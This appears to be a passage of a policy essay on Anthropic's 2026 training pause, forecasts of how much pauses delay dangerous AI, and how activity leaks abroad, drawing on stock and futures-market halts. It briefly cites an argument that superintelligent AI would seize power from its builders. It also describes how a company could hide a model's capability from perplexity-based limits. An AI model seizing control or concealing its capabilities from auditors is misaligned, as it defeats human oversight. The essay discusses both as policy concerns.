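Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. It also wanted to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying the company could extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

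Customers kept access to the current Claude models, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable.

A separate measure comes closer to a pause of service. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced it makes. Customers don't have to switch when a company holds back a model it has never sold. But if a rival releases a better one in the meantime, they may gradually move to it, and Anthropic then loses future business rather than present use.

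Investors didn't seem worried about this. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81 billion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose on news of the pause, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, and the rise may only mean that investors thought six weeks was too short to matter.

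*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up about half its lead.

A commenter on that post asked whether the pause had changed anything. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model, it might have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei's wording suggests the company had planned to begin in November, but only its internal schedule could show how much work it put off.

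### Why six weeks might become three days

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland estimates that the 42-day training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so about 94% of the delay does not postpone them.

Much of the explanation is that Anthropic delayed a training run but didn't stop research. Its staff can still test ideas in small experiments and improve existing models through post-training. When the large run begins in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November, so it produces a somewhat better model than it would have if it had started earlier.

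The group's forecasting model tracks this process over time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the model relates AI abilities to "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in the methods that use it. A pause in training holds back the computing power part of that total while research continues to improve the methods.

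The model also has to estimate when AI will take over programming at AI companies. The forecasters' preferred method starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They work out how long it takes for uplift minus 1 to double, then extend the trend. For example, if AI made engineers three times as fast, uplift minus 1 would be 2. After two doublings it would be 8, and engineers would be nine times as fast.

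AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The forecast relies partly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

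The same forecasting model predicts larger effects for measures that restrict research itself. One such measure is a waiting period between finishing a new AI model and using it to help develop the next one. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days.

| Measure | What has to wait or shrink | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | One pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
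| 14-day waiting period | Use of each new model in research | About 2 weeks until AI matches top human AI researchers |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Use of each new model in research | About 2 months until the same point |
| 15% limit on computing power for research into capabilities | Most of that research | About a year until the "intelligence explosion" |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and uses a different endpoint, the point at which AI research done by AI greatly accelerates progress. The rows also differ in scope, because the training delay happens once, while the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies repeat the wait for successive models.

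Even the waiting periods lose some of their effect, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

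These estimates don't independently confirm one another, because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its forecasting model. The group also thinks AI development should slow down much more. Lifland describes the results for waiting periods as medians of very wide distributions, and suspects the training delay figure is a little too low. But it would have to be several times too low to change the basic result, and the reason for that result doesn't depend on the exact number.

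The estimate also covers only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the pause may be worth much more than three days.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

If a company keeps finding better methods during a pause but can't use them in a large training run, it can catch up quickly once the run begins. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this unused progress an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Someone may also steal or leak the methods before then, which would speed up a rival.

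After exchange failures, European traders likewise made up much of the trading they had missed. But a pause can be useful even if the provider later makes up the delayed training. As Larsen and colleagues point out, an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained. Six weeks of security work may be worth having even if the next model fully catches up.

### How much can one company delay?

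Even if rivals don't speed up, a pause by one company can delay a dangerous model by less than the length of the pause. Suppose company A would build such a model in 10 months and company B in 12. If A pauses for one month, the first dangerous model arrives a month later. If A pauses for a year, B builds one first, and the delay is only two months. A pause by B alone, the slower company, would not change the date of the first model.

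A lone pause can therefore postpone the first dangerous model by no more than the leader's lead over the next company, as long as the others don't change their plans. US companies are only a few months apart, so the limit is a few months however long the leader stops. Six weeks may well be within that limit, so Anthropic's own continuing research could undo most of the pause's effect before any rival overtook the company.

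A can lose its lead without any leakage. If B continues at its old speed, the leakage rate is zero because activity elsewhere hasn't increased. Total development falls by as much as A's does, but B now leads. The rate would rise above zero if B hired researchers who left A, rented chips that A no longer needed or used money from new customers to train a larger model. It would fall below zero if B had been racing mainly to keep up with A and now slowed down.

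People can therefore reach different conclusions about the same pause, depending on whether they judge it by the date of the first dangerous model or by the total amount of development. The date matters most to those worried about any company reaching a dangerous ability, while the total matters more to those worried about how many powerful models are in use.

### Safety rules with an eye on rivals

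Each leading AI company has published a safety framework, a set of rules for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. These frameworks have long made some allowance for competitors that don't follow similar rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

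In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind offered its recommended safeguards partly as advice to the whole industry, since one company's precautions achieve less if others don't take them. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a policy that had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do, and argued that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones could be left to set the pace.

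Each of these rules is reasonable for one company, but together they may keep every company going because none wants to be the only one that has stopped. European market makers have the reverse problem during an outage, when they may all stay out because none wants to be the only one still trading. Most members of either group would change course if the others did too.

Anthropic's pause in November shows that a company acting alone can do more than its rules require, but the pause is not a promise to stop for as long as necessary. In his essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

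### The case for staying in the race

Amodei argues against stopping altogether mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and because he thinks a leading company can draw others toward better safety practices. For example, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

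RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put the argument in numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. If the careful company stops alone and the rival builds it instead, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that rivals will slow down too. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. A company that stops completely then needs at least a two-thirds chance of persuading the others to join, because two-thirds of 90% plus one-third of 60% is 80%.

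A short delay could be justified by a much smaller increase in the chance of a joint slowdown. If a six-week delay made the less careful rival only 5 percentage points more likely to finish first, the loss would be one percentage point (5% of 20). A joint slowdown would gain ten points, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made a joint slowdown at least 10 percentage points more likely. All these probabilities are guesses, and people who think the careful company is no safer than its rivals would see no loss in falling behind.

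### Do rivals follow the leader?

The opposing argument is that the leader speeds up the others. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, arguing that Anthropic's race for the lead causes other companies to race too. Amodei also admits that a company can set an example on safety from second place, so in Mowshowitz's view the influence gained by leading doesn't justify the extra speed.

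Slowing the leader may also directly slow companies that copy it. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation). In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this point about Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distill and worse methods to steal. The same applies to a smaller American company that learns from Claude, but much less to a close competitor with its own methods, data and chips.

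The stock market cases fit this distinction fairly well. OpenAI and Google don't need Claude to train a model, so they are more like Nasdaq, which kept trading without the NYSE in 2015, than like the smaller venues that depended on Xetra. Traders who waited for an exchange to reopen could also hope for a better price, but a close competitor would gain no such advantage by waiting for Anthropic, unless it hoped to learn from the safety work.

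So the largest rivals will probably carry on if one company pauses alone, unless someone persuades them to stop. Some signs suggest they could be persuaded. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By that evening, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. But two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had publicly opposed slowing down.

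A company gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, but Anthropic made a sacrifice its rivals could see when it delayed its own training run in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. His proposal doesn't show that Anthropic's pause drew rivals toward a joint slowdown, because pressure for one was already growing. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in the summer asking for ways to pace AI development.

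A joint limit would also need a signal that everyone trusts. Stock exchanges halt when the S&P 500 is down 7%, a figure that any trader can check. Pachocki's limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, but a company could hide its model's capability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise. An auditor would spot that trick easily, but catching subtler versions might require inspecting each company's training data and methods.

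## If one country acts alone: futures trading and AI

Unlike a company, a government can order every exchange or AI developer in its territory to stop, but the activity may still move abroad, where other governments make the rules. Stock index futures are a good test of this because a foreign exchange can offer futures on another country's shares without trading the shares themselves.

### Osaka tightens its rules and Singapore grows

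Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, began trading in Singapore in 1986 and in Osaka in 1988. Osaka soon had most of the trading. After Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the Ministry of Finance blamed futures for the volatility, and Osaka began to restrict them.

Its main tool was margin, the deposit a trader puts up against possible losses. Customers' margin rose from 9% of a contract's value to 15% in August 1990, 20% in January 1991, 25% in June and 30% in December, according to *Some Evidence on the Re-Regulation of Japanese Equity Derivatives Markets* (Bongartz, 1995). Osaka also doubled commissions in March 1992.

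With the index at 20,000, one Osaka contract covered ¥20 million of shares, and a customer had to post a 30% margin, or ¥6 million, to hold it. In Singapore, where the margin was 15% in December 1993, the same position required ¥3 million.

Osaka also slowed price changes. When buy and sell orders were out of balance, it suspended trading and moved an indicative price in small steps until they matched. The limit on these moves was 90 points every five minutes at first, but only 30 from June 1991. After news that justified a 300-point fall, the price then took about 50 minutes to fall that far, compared with about 17 under the old limit. Singapore's traders, who shouted their orders in a pit, could keep trading in the meantime.

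*The Contribution of a Satellite Market to Price Discovery* (Covrig, Ding and Low, 2004) gives the yearly volumes. In the table, two Singapore contracts count as one because each was half the size of an Osaka contract.

| Year | Osaka, millions of contracts | Singapore, millions of contracts | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 1993 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 1994 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 32% |
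| 1995 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 1996 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 26% |
| 1998 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 25% |
| 2000 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 23% |

Most of the trading that Osaka lost between 1992 and 1994 disappeared rather than moving to Singapore. Osaka's annual volume fell by 5.7 million contracts while Singapore's rose by 1.4 million, so the leakage rate was about 0.25. Singapore's share nearly tripled, partly because total trading fell by a third.

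The table also starts after Osaka's largest fall in volume. According to Bongartz, Osaka's daily volume dropped 46% from 1991 to 1992, which puts the 1991 total at about 22 million contracts. By 1994 its annual volume was nearly 16 million contracts lower than in 1991. Even if every contract traded in Singapore in 1994 had come from Osaka, the rate would be only 0.18.

Some of the missing trades probably went to places these figures don't cover. Trading in Nikkei options, for example, shifted to private deals that securities companies arranged in Tokyo and booked in London. Government pressure also stopped some trading altogether. In February 1992 the ministry began an unusually thorough audit of Morgan Stanley, one of the largest index arbitrageurs. A week later the firm's arbitrage trading had fallen to 5.6 million shares from an average of 22 million in the preceding weeks. That August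 the ministry asked banks not to hedge their shares by selling futures, a request that a Japanese bank could hardly satisfy by selling them in Singapore instead.

#### Did the restrictions cause the shift?

In *Race to the Center*, Ito and Lin (1996) found that when either exchange raised its margin, its own volume fell and trading shifted to the other. But they attribute Osaka's loss of market share only partly to higher costs.

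Osaka's price limits may have mattered as much. Singapore's volume kept growing even when it raised its own margin from 11% to about 15%, and Bongartz lists the smoother trading there among the main reasons traders left Osaka. Osaka halted trading whenever the next trade would have been more than ¥30 from the last one (¥60 from February 1994). *Intraday trading halts in the Nikkei futures market* (Martens and Steenbeek, 2001) found that these halts generally failed to reduce volatility or prevent price jumps, at least partly because traders could use Singapore.

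Frino, Harris and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between satellite and home market volumes*, reject the idea that the foreign exchange took trading from the home exchange. They estimate that a 10% increase in Singapore's Nikkei turnover raised Osaka's by 6.6%. This is plausible on an ordinary day, when arbitrageurs buy on one exchange and sell on the other, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when one exchange doubles the deposit it requires, the case Ito and Lin examined. *The trading dynamics of close-substitute futures markets* found that Osaka's margin policy affected trading on both exchanges, and recommended that regulators of such markets coordinate or at least communicate.

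Osaka kept at least two-thirds of the trading throughout, although *International linkages in Nikkei Stock Index futures markets* (Booth, Lee and Tse, 1996) describes it as more regulated and much more expensive than Singapore. Large Japanese institutions made up more of Osaka's customers than of Singapore's, and they may have found it harder to leave.

#### How much came back

Osaka cut its margin to 15% by 1995, and Singapore's share slipped to about a quarter. Covrig and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the collapse of Barings, a British bank whose Singapore trader, Nick Leeson, had lost a fortune on Nikkei futures. Singapore still kept more than half of the market share it had gained since 1992.

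Singapore also kept a large influence on prices. Covrig and colleagues estimate how much each market's trades contributed to finding a new price after news. Singapore accounted for 42% of the futures markets' contribution but only 24% of their volume, so its traders seem to have included many of the best informed.

Traders reacted differently when Osaka closed briefly. Singapore had about 42% fewer trades in the minutes around the opening, lunch break and close when it was the only exchange open than when both were open. The Tokyo stock market was also closed for most of those minutes, so traders lacked fresh share prices. Still, traders can wait for a lunch break to end, which they can't do with a doubled margin requirement that applies every day.

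Closing the NYSE for a day has a similar effect abroad. Dodd and Frijns (2013), in *NYSE Closure and Global Liquidity*, studied US public holidays and the two days in 2012 when Hurricane Sandy closed the exchange. Trading in foreign companies' shares on their home exchanges fell by 27% to 28% for companies also listed on the NYSE and by 20% to 22% for the others. The leakage rate was negative, though most of these closures were holidays known in advance.

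#### Japan asks Singapore to follow

Japanese officials pressed Singapore to adopt rules more like Osaka's. According to Bongartz, talks began in autumn 1992 and continued the next spring without agreement. Nikkei futures made up much of the Singapore exchange's business, and the exchange gained customers whenever Osaka tightened its rules.

American exchanges had less to lose, and in 1990 Japan pressured the American Stock Exchange into delisting its Nikkei warrants, which let investors bet on the index.

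Japan also had a possible means of enforcement, because the newspaper company Nihon Keizai Shimbun managed the index and licensed it to exchanges in Singapore and Chicago. In 1992 the finance minister announced that a new index contract would eventually replace Nikkei 225 futures in Osaka. But the foreign exchanges wanted to keep the old contract, and few traders took up the new one.

The restrictions did protect Osaka's exchange without Singapore's cooperation, even though some of the trading had left. Barings had built up positions on both exchanges before it failed in 1995, and Bongartz argues that the large margin payments Osaka required covered the losses there without help from other members.

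### China's curbs in 2015

China went much further after its stock market lost more than 40% of its value in 2015. In August and September, the China Financial Futures Exchange raised margin from 10% to 40% of a contract's value (Caixin Global, *China Relaxes Curbs on Stock-Index Futures Trading*, 2017). The fee on a trade worth 1 million yuan rose from 150 yuan to 2,300. Investors who weren't hedging could open no more than 10 positions in a contract, down from 600 (Ren, *Relaxation on index futures ruled out by exchange*).

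Trading in futures on the CSI 300, the main index of mainland Chinese shares, was 99.5% lower in June 2016 than in June 2015. June 2015 was an exceptionally busy month, but little trading was left a year later by any standard.

Chinese brokers soon began to promote Singapore's future on the FTSE China A50, an index of the largest mainland companies. One advertisement, quoted in Gulf Times' *Chinese brokers shut out of own futures market try Singapore*, read "Goodbye, China Financial Futures Exchange; Hello, FTSE A50!" One Monday that September, traders bought and sold 281,000 of the nearest-dated Singapore contracts, more than ten times the number of CSI 300 contracts, according to China Daily (2015).

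Singapore overtook its rival in contract numbers mainly because trading in China had collapsed, rather than because trading had moved to Singapore. The Singapore exchange had been almost as busy before the curbs. It averaged 238,447 contracts a day in November 2014 (Mondo Visione, *SGX FTSE China A50 Futures doubles volume*), and its busiest day in January 2015 reached 594,551 (Mondo Visione, *SGX FTSE China A50 Index Futures Volumes And Open Interest Grows*, 2015).

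A Singapore contract also covered only about $10,000 of shares, compared with about $150,000 for a CSI 300 contract, so Singapore's 281,000 contracts were worth less than $3 billion. If the roughly 28,000 contracts traded in China that Monday were 1% of the daily number in June, the curbs had removed about $400 billion of trading a day. Even if all of the Singapore trading had moved there from China, the leakage rate would have been about 0.01.

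One reason is that China limits how much money its residents can take abroad, and they would have to move money to Singapore to post margin there. Much of the lost trading also came from speculators who bought and sold the same contracts many times a day, which few of them could easily do elsewhere.

China began to relax the curbs in February 2017. In the first half of 2019, its trading volume was far higher than a year earlier, but trading in Singapore was also growing rapidly, according to the futures industry's trade association (FIA, 2019). The recovery in China doesn't seem to have taken business from Singapore.

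### A street market in 1914

When the First World War began, the NYSE closed from July 31 to December 12, 1914. Its president, Henry Noble, explains in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis* (1915) that the world's other main exchanges had already closed. The NYSE feared that Europeans would sell their American shares all at once in the only large market still open.

The regional US exchanges closed too, so sellers had almost nowhere to sell. Within two weeks, a crowd of brokers was trading in New Street, behind the exchange. *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* (Silber, 2003) describes how the exchange tried to contain this trading by threatening to punish members who took part. It also persuaded the leading newspapers not to print New Street prices, but a newspaper that normally covered theater and horse racing printed them.

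About 35 brokers traded an average of 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day there from September to November, and as many as 40,000 on some days in October. The NYSE had traded about 250,000 shares a day in the same companies in the month before it closed. The leakage rate was therefore about 0.03 to 0.05 on average and 0.16 on the busiest days.

Trading cost more in New Street than on the NYSE, with an average bid-ask spread in Silber's sample of 2.47% of the share price, compared with 1.34%. Prices were still reasonable, at about 2.5% below the last NYSE prices in September and almost 9% below in late October, when the war news was worse. Bender and Schneider, in *More News from New Street*, have since collected prices for the whole closure.

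The street market disappeared when the NYSE reopened. The Treasury had wanted to keep the exchange closed until the new Federal Reserve Banks were running in November. Silber argues that the street market helped, because people who urgently needed to sell could do so there instead of demanding that the NYSE reopen. Allowing a small amount of activity outside a pause can therefore help the pause last longer.

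### Getting around a national ban on AI

Use is the part of AI that moves abroad most easily, because people can reach a foreign service through its website. In an early example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on March 31, 2023, to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until April 28.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also began using tools for avoiding blocks more often. The best known is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country so that the user appears to be there.

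The recovery doesn't show how many programmers went back to ChatGPT, since some may have switched to another tool or worked without one. The evidence is also from 2023, when ChatGPT had few good rivals and programmers used it for small pieces of code. Programmers now have more alternatives, but they also give AI tools much larger tasks, so a sudden block would disrupt more of their work.

A national ban could stop most business use of AI while many individuals ignored it. A student could get around the ban with a VPN, but a VPN would help a hospital less, because its patient records, invoices and contract would be evidence that it had broken the law.

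If a government instead ordered its own companies to switch off their models everywhere, a VPN wouldn't restore access. Users would have to turn to a foreign provider or run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

### Models that nobody can recall

In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered another block, on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had already published the parameters of its main model, so anyone with enough chips could run a copy. American companies soon offered it from their own servers.

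The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives some idea of what users would lose by switching to open models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If China alone withdrew its open models, Ergo would be the nearest replacement, though people could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

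The gap is larger for some abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A model three months behind is nearly as good for summarizing contracts, but a government worried about hacking could use the extra months to fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model that it can't switch off.

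Both estimates compare released models. A US company may have a better model that it hasn't released, so its real lead in development could be longer.

Running a large open model also takes a lot of computing power. A company can download one in hours, but if millions of people lost their usual AI service on the same day, the remaining providers would run short of chips, as rivals might if only one company paused.

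### Could China take over development?

Like a pause by one company, a pause by the United States alone can delay the first dangerous model by no more than the US lead. If Chinese developers are three months behind and keep their present speed, a one-year US pause would delay that model by about three months and leave China nine months ahead.

That assumes Chinese developers could lead as quickly as they follow, even without newer American models to copy.

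They also have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

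A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. This compares two sites, not two countries, and a developer could spread the work over several sites or find a method that needs less computing. Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones despite the computing shortage, but the shortage would probably slow Chinese developers more if they had to find the next advance themselves.

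Suppose an American company would build a dangerous model in 10 months and a Chinese company in 13. A one-year US pause would then delay the first dangerous model by three months. If the Chinese company would need 20 months without American models to learn from, the delay would be 10 months. Nobody has measured well how much Chinese companies depend on American models, though this largely determines how long a US pause could delay a dangerous model.

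### Renting chips and moving staff

When one country pauses AI development, foreign rivals can continue the work, but so can the paused company. It can rent chips in another country, send its training data there, and download the trained model.

Chinese developers have moved work abroad to get around US limits on chip exports. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives Abroad* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there.

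An American company could do the same in Europe or the Persian Gulf if a US pause covered only data centers in the United States. A rule that applied to American companies wherever they trained would prevent this. Similarly, Japan's finance ministry could influence Japanese banks more easily than it could influence the Singapore exchange.

Such a rule would not stop a company's employees from resigning and joining a foreign developer. Many would have options abroad. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2024) found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. They would take knowledge of the best methods with them but would still need chips.

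A government can also restrict its citizens' work abroad. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a license. A similar rule for AI research would be harder to enforce, because a researcher can help a foreign team just by talking to them.

Users can switch to foreign AI services in days and researchers can take jobs abroad in months, but large data centers usually take years to build. A short national pause would therefore send more AI use abroad than AI development, unless foreign data centers had many spare chips.

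### Export controls as a rule that crosses borders

When the exchange that lists a stock halts trading in it, other US venues must halt too, because they all answer to the same regulator. Foreign AI developers don't answer to the US government, but most of them want chips that depend on American technology.

The United States uses this dependence through its foreign direct product rule. Under the rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US export law if it was made with American software or equipment. The most advanced chips also require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them to China.

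Export controls would matter even more during a pause. If American developers stopped buying chips for new models, suppliers would look for other customers and might cut their prices. Climate economists worry about the same effect with oil, where one country burning less can lower the price and encourage others to burn more.

In an invented example, American developers buy 80 of every 100 advanced chips and foreign developers buy 20. The Americans then stop buying, and foreign developers buy 30 of the 80 chips the Americans would have bought. The leakage rate, measured in chips, is 30 ÷ 80, or about 0.38. If export controls keep foreign purchases at 20, the leakage rate is zero.

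The controls don't reach chips that foreign developers already own, and they give China a reason to make more of its own. Governments also change their minds about them. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

Export law can also cover access to a model, as it did in the US directive that led to Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026. But export rules cannot remove an open-weight model from computers that already have a copy.

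### Should one country stop first?

Some advocates of a pause would accept one country starting alone. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty, but its *PauseAI Proposal* also urges individual countries to pause right away, especially the United States, where most leading developers are based.

If Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are right that a US slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American models, the leakage rate for development could even be negative.

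Another argument is that winning the race would be worth little. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent AI would take power from its builders instead of giving them more. A country that believed this would have no reason to build such a system first, but it would still want to stop others from building one.

Other people want a national pause for reasons that leakage hardly affects. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new US data centers, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. Virginia residents who oppose a data center because they worry about their electricity bills get what they want even if it is built in Norway instead. Osaka's margin requirements similarly protected its own exchange from Barings.

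Leakage matters far more to people who fear that AI could kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call for a worldwide ban because, they argue, a superintelligence built in any country would threaten every country. By that reasoning, a country that stops alone gains some time at best.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a joint halt might require. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, a level the largest models had already passed in 2022. Inspectors would track AI chips to check for cheating, so that members would not have to rely on trust. Members would also withhold chips from countries that refused to join. The proposal's supporters admit that the political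 will for it does not yet exist.

Amodei objects to a complete halt because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. This objection is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a pause that is shorter than the US lead or that comes with strict chip controls.

The two camps also disagree about whether stopping first would help bring about an agreement. Japan's experience is discouraging, because it tightened its rules, failed to persuade Singapore to follow and then cut its margin requirement to 15%, the level Singapore had set in 1993. But Singapore had little to fear from more futures trading, whereas China's leaders may fear losing control of AI. If they do, a US pause would remove one of their main reasons to hurry, but if they mostly want to win, the pause would give them a chance to pull ahead.
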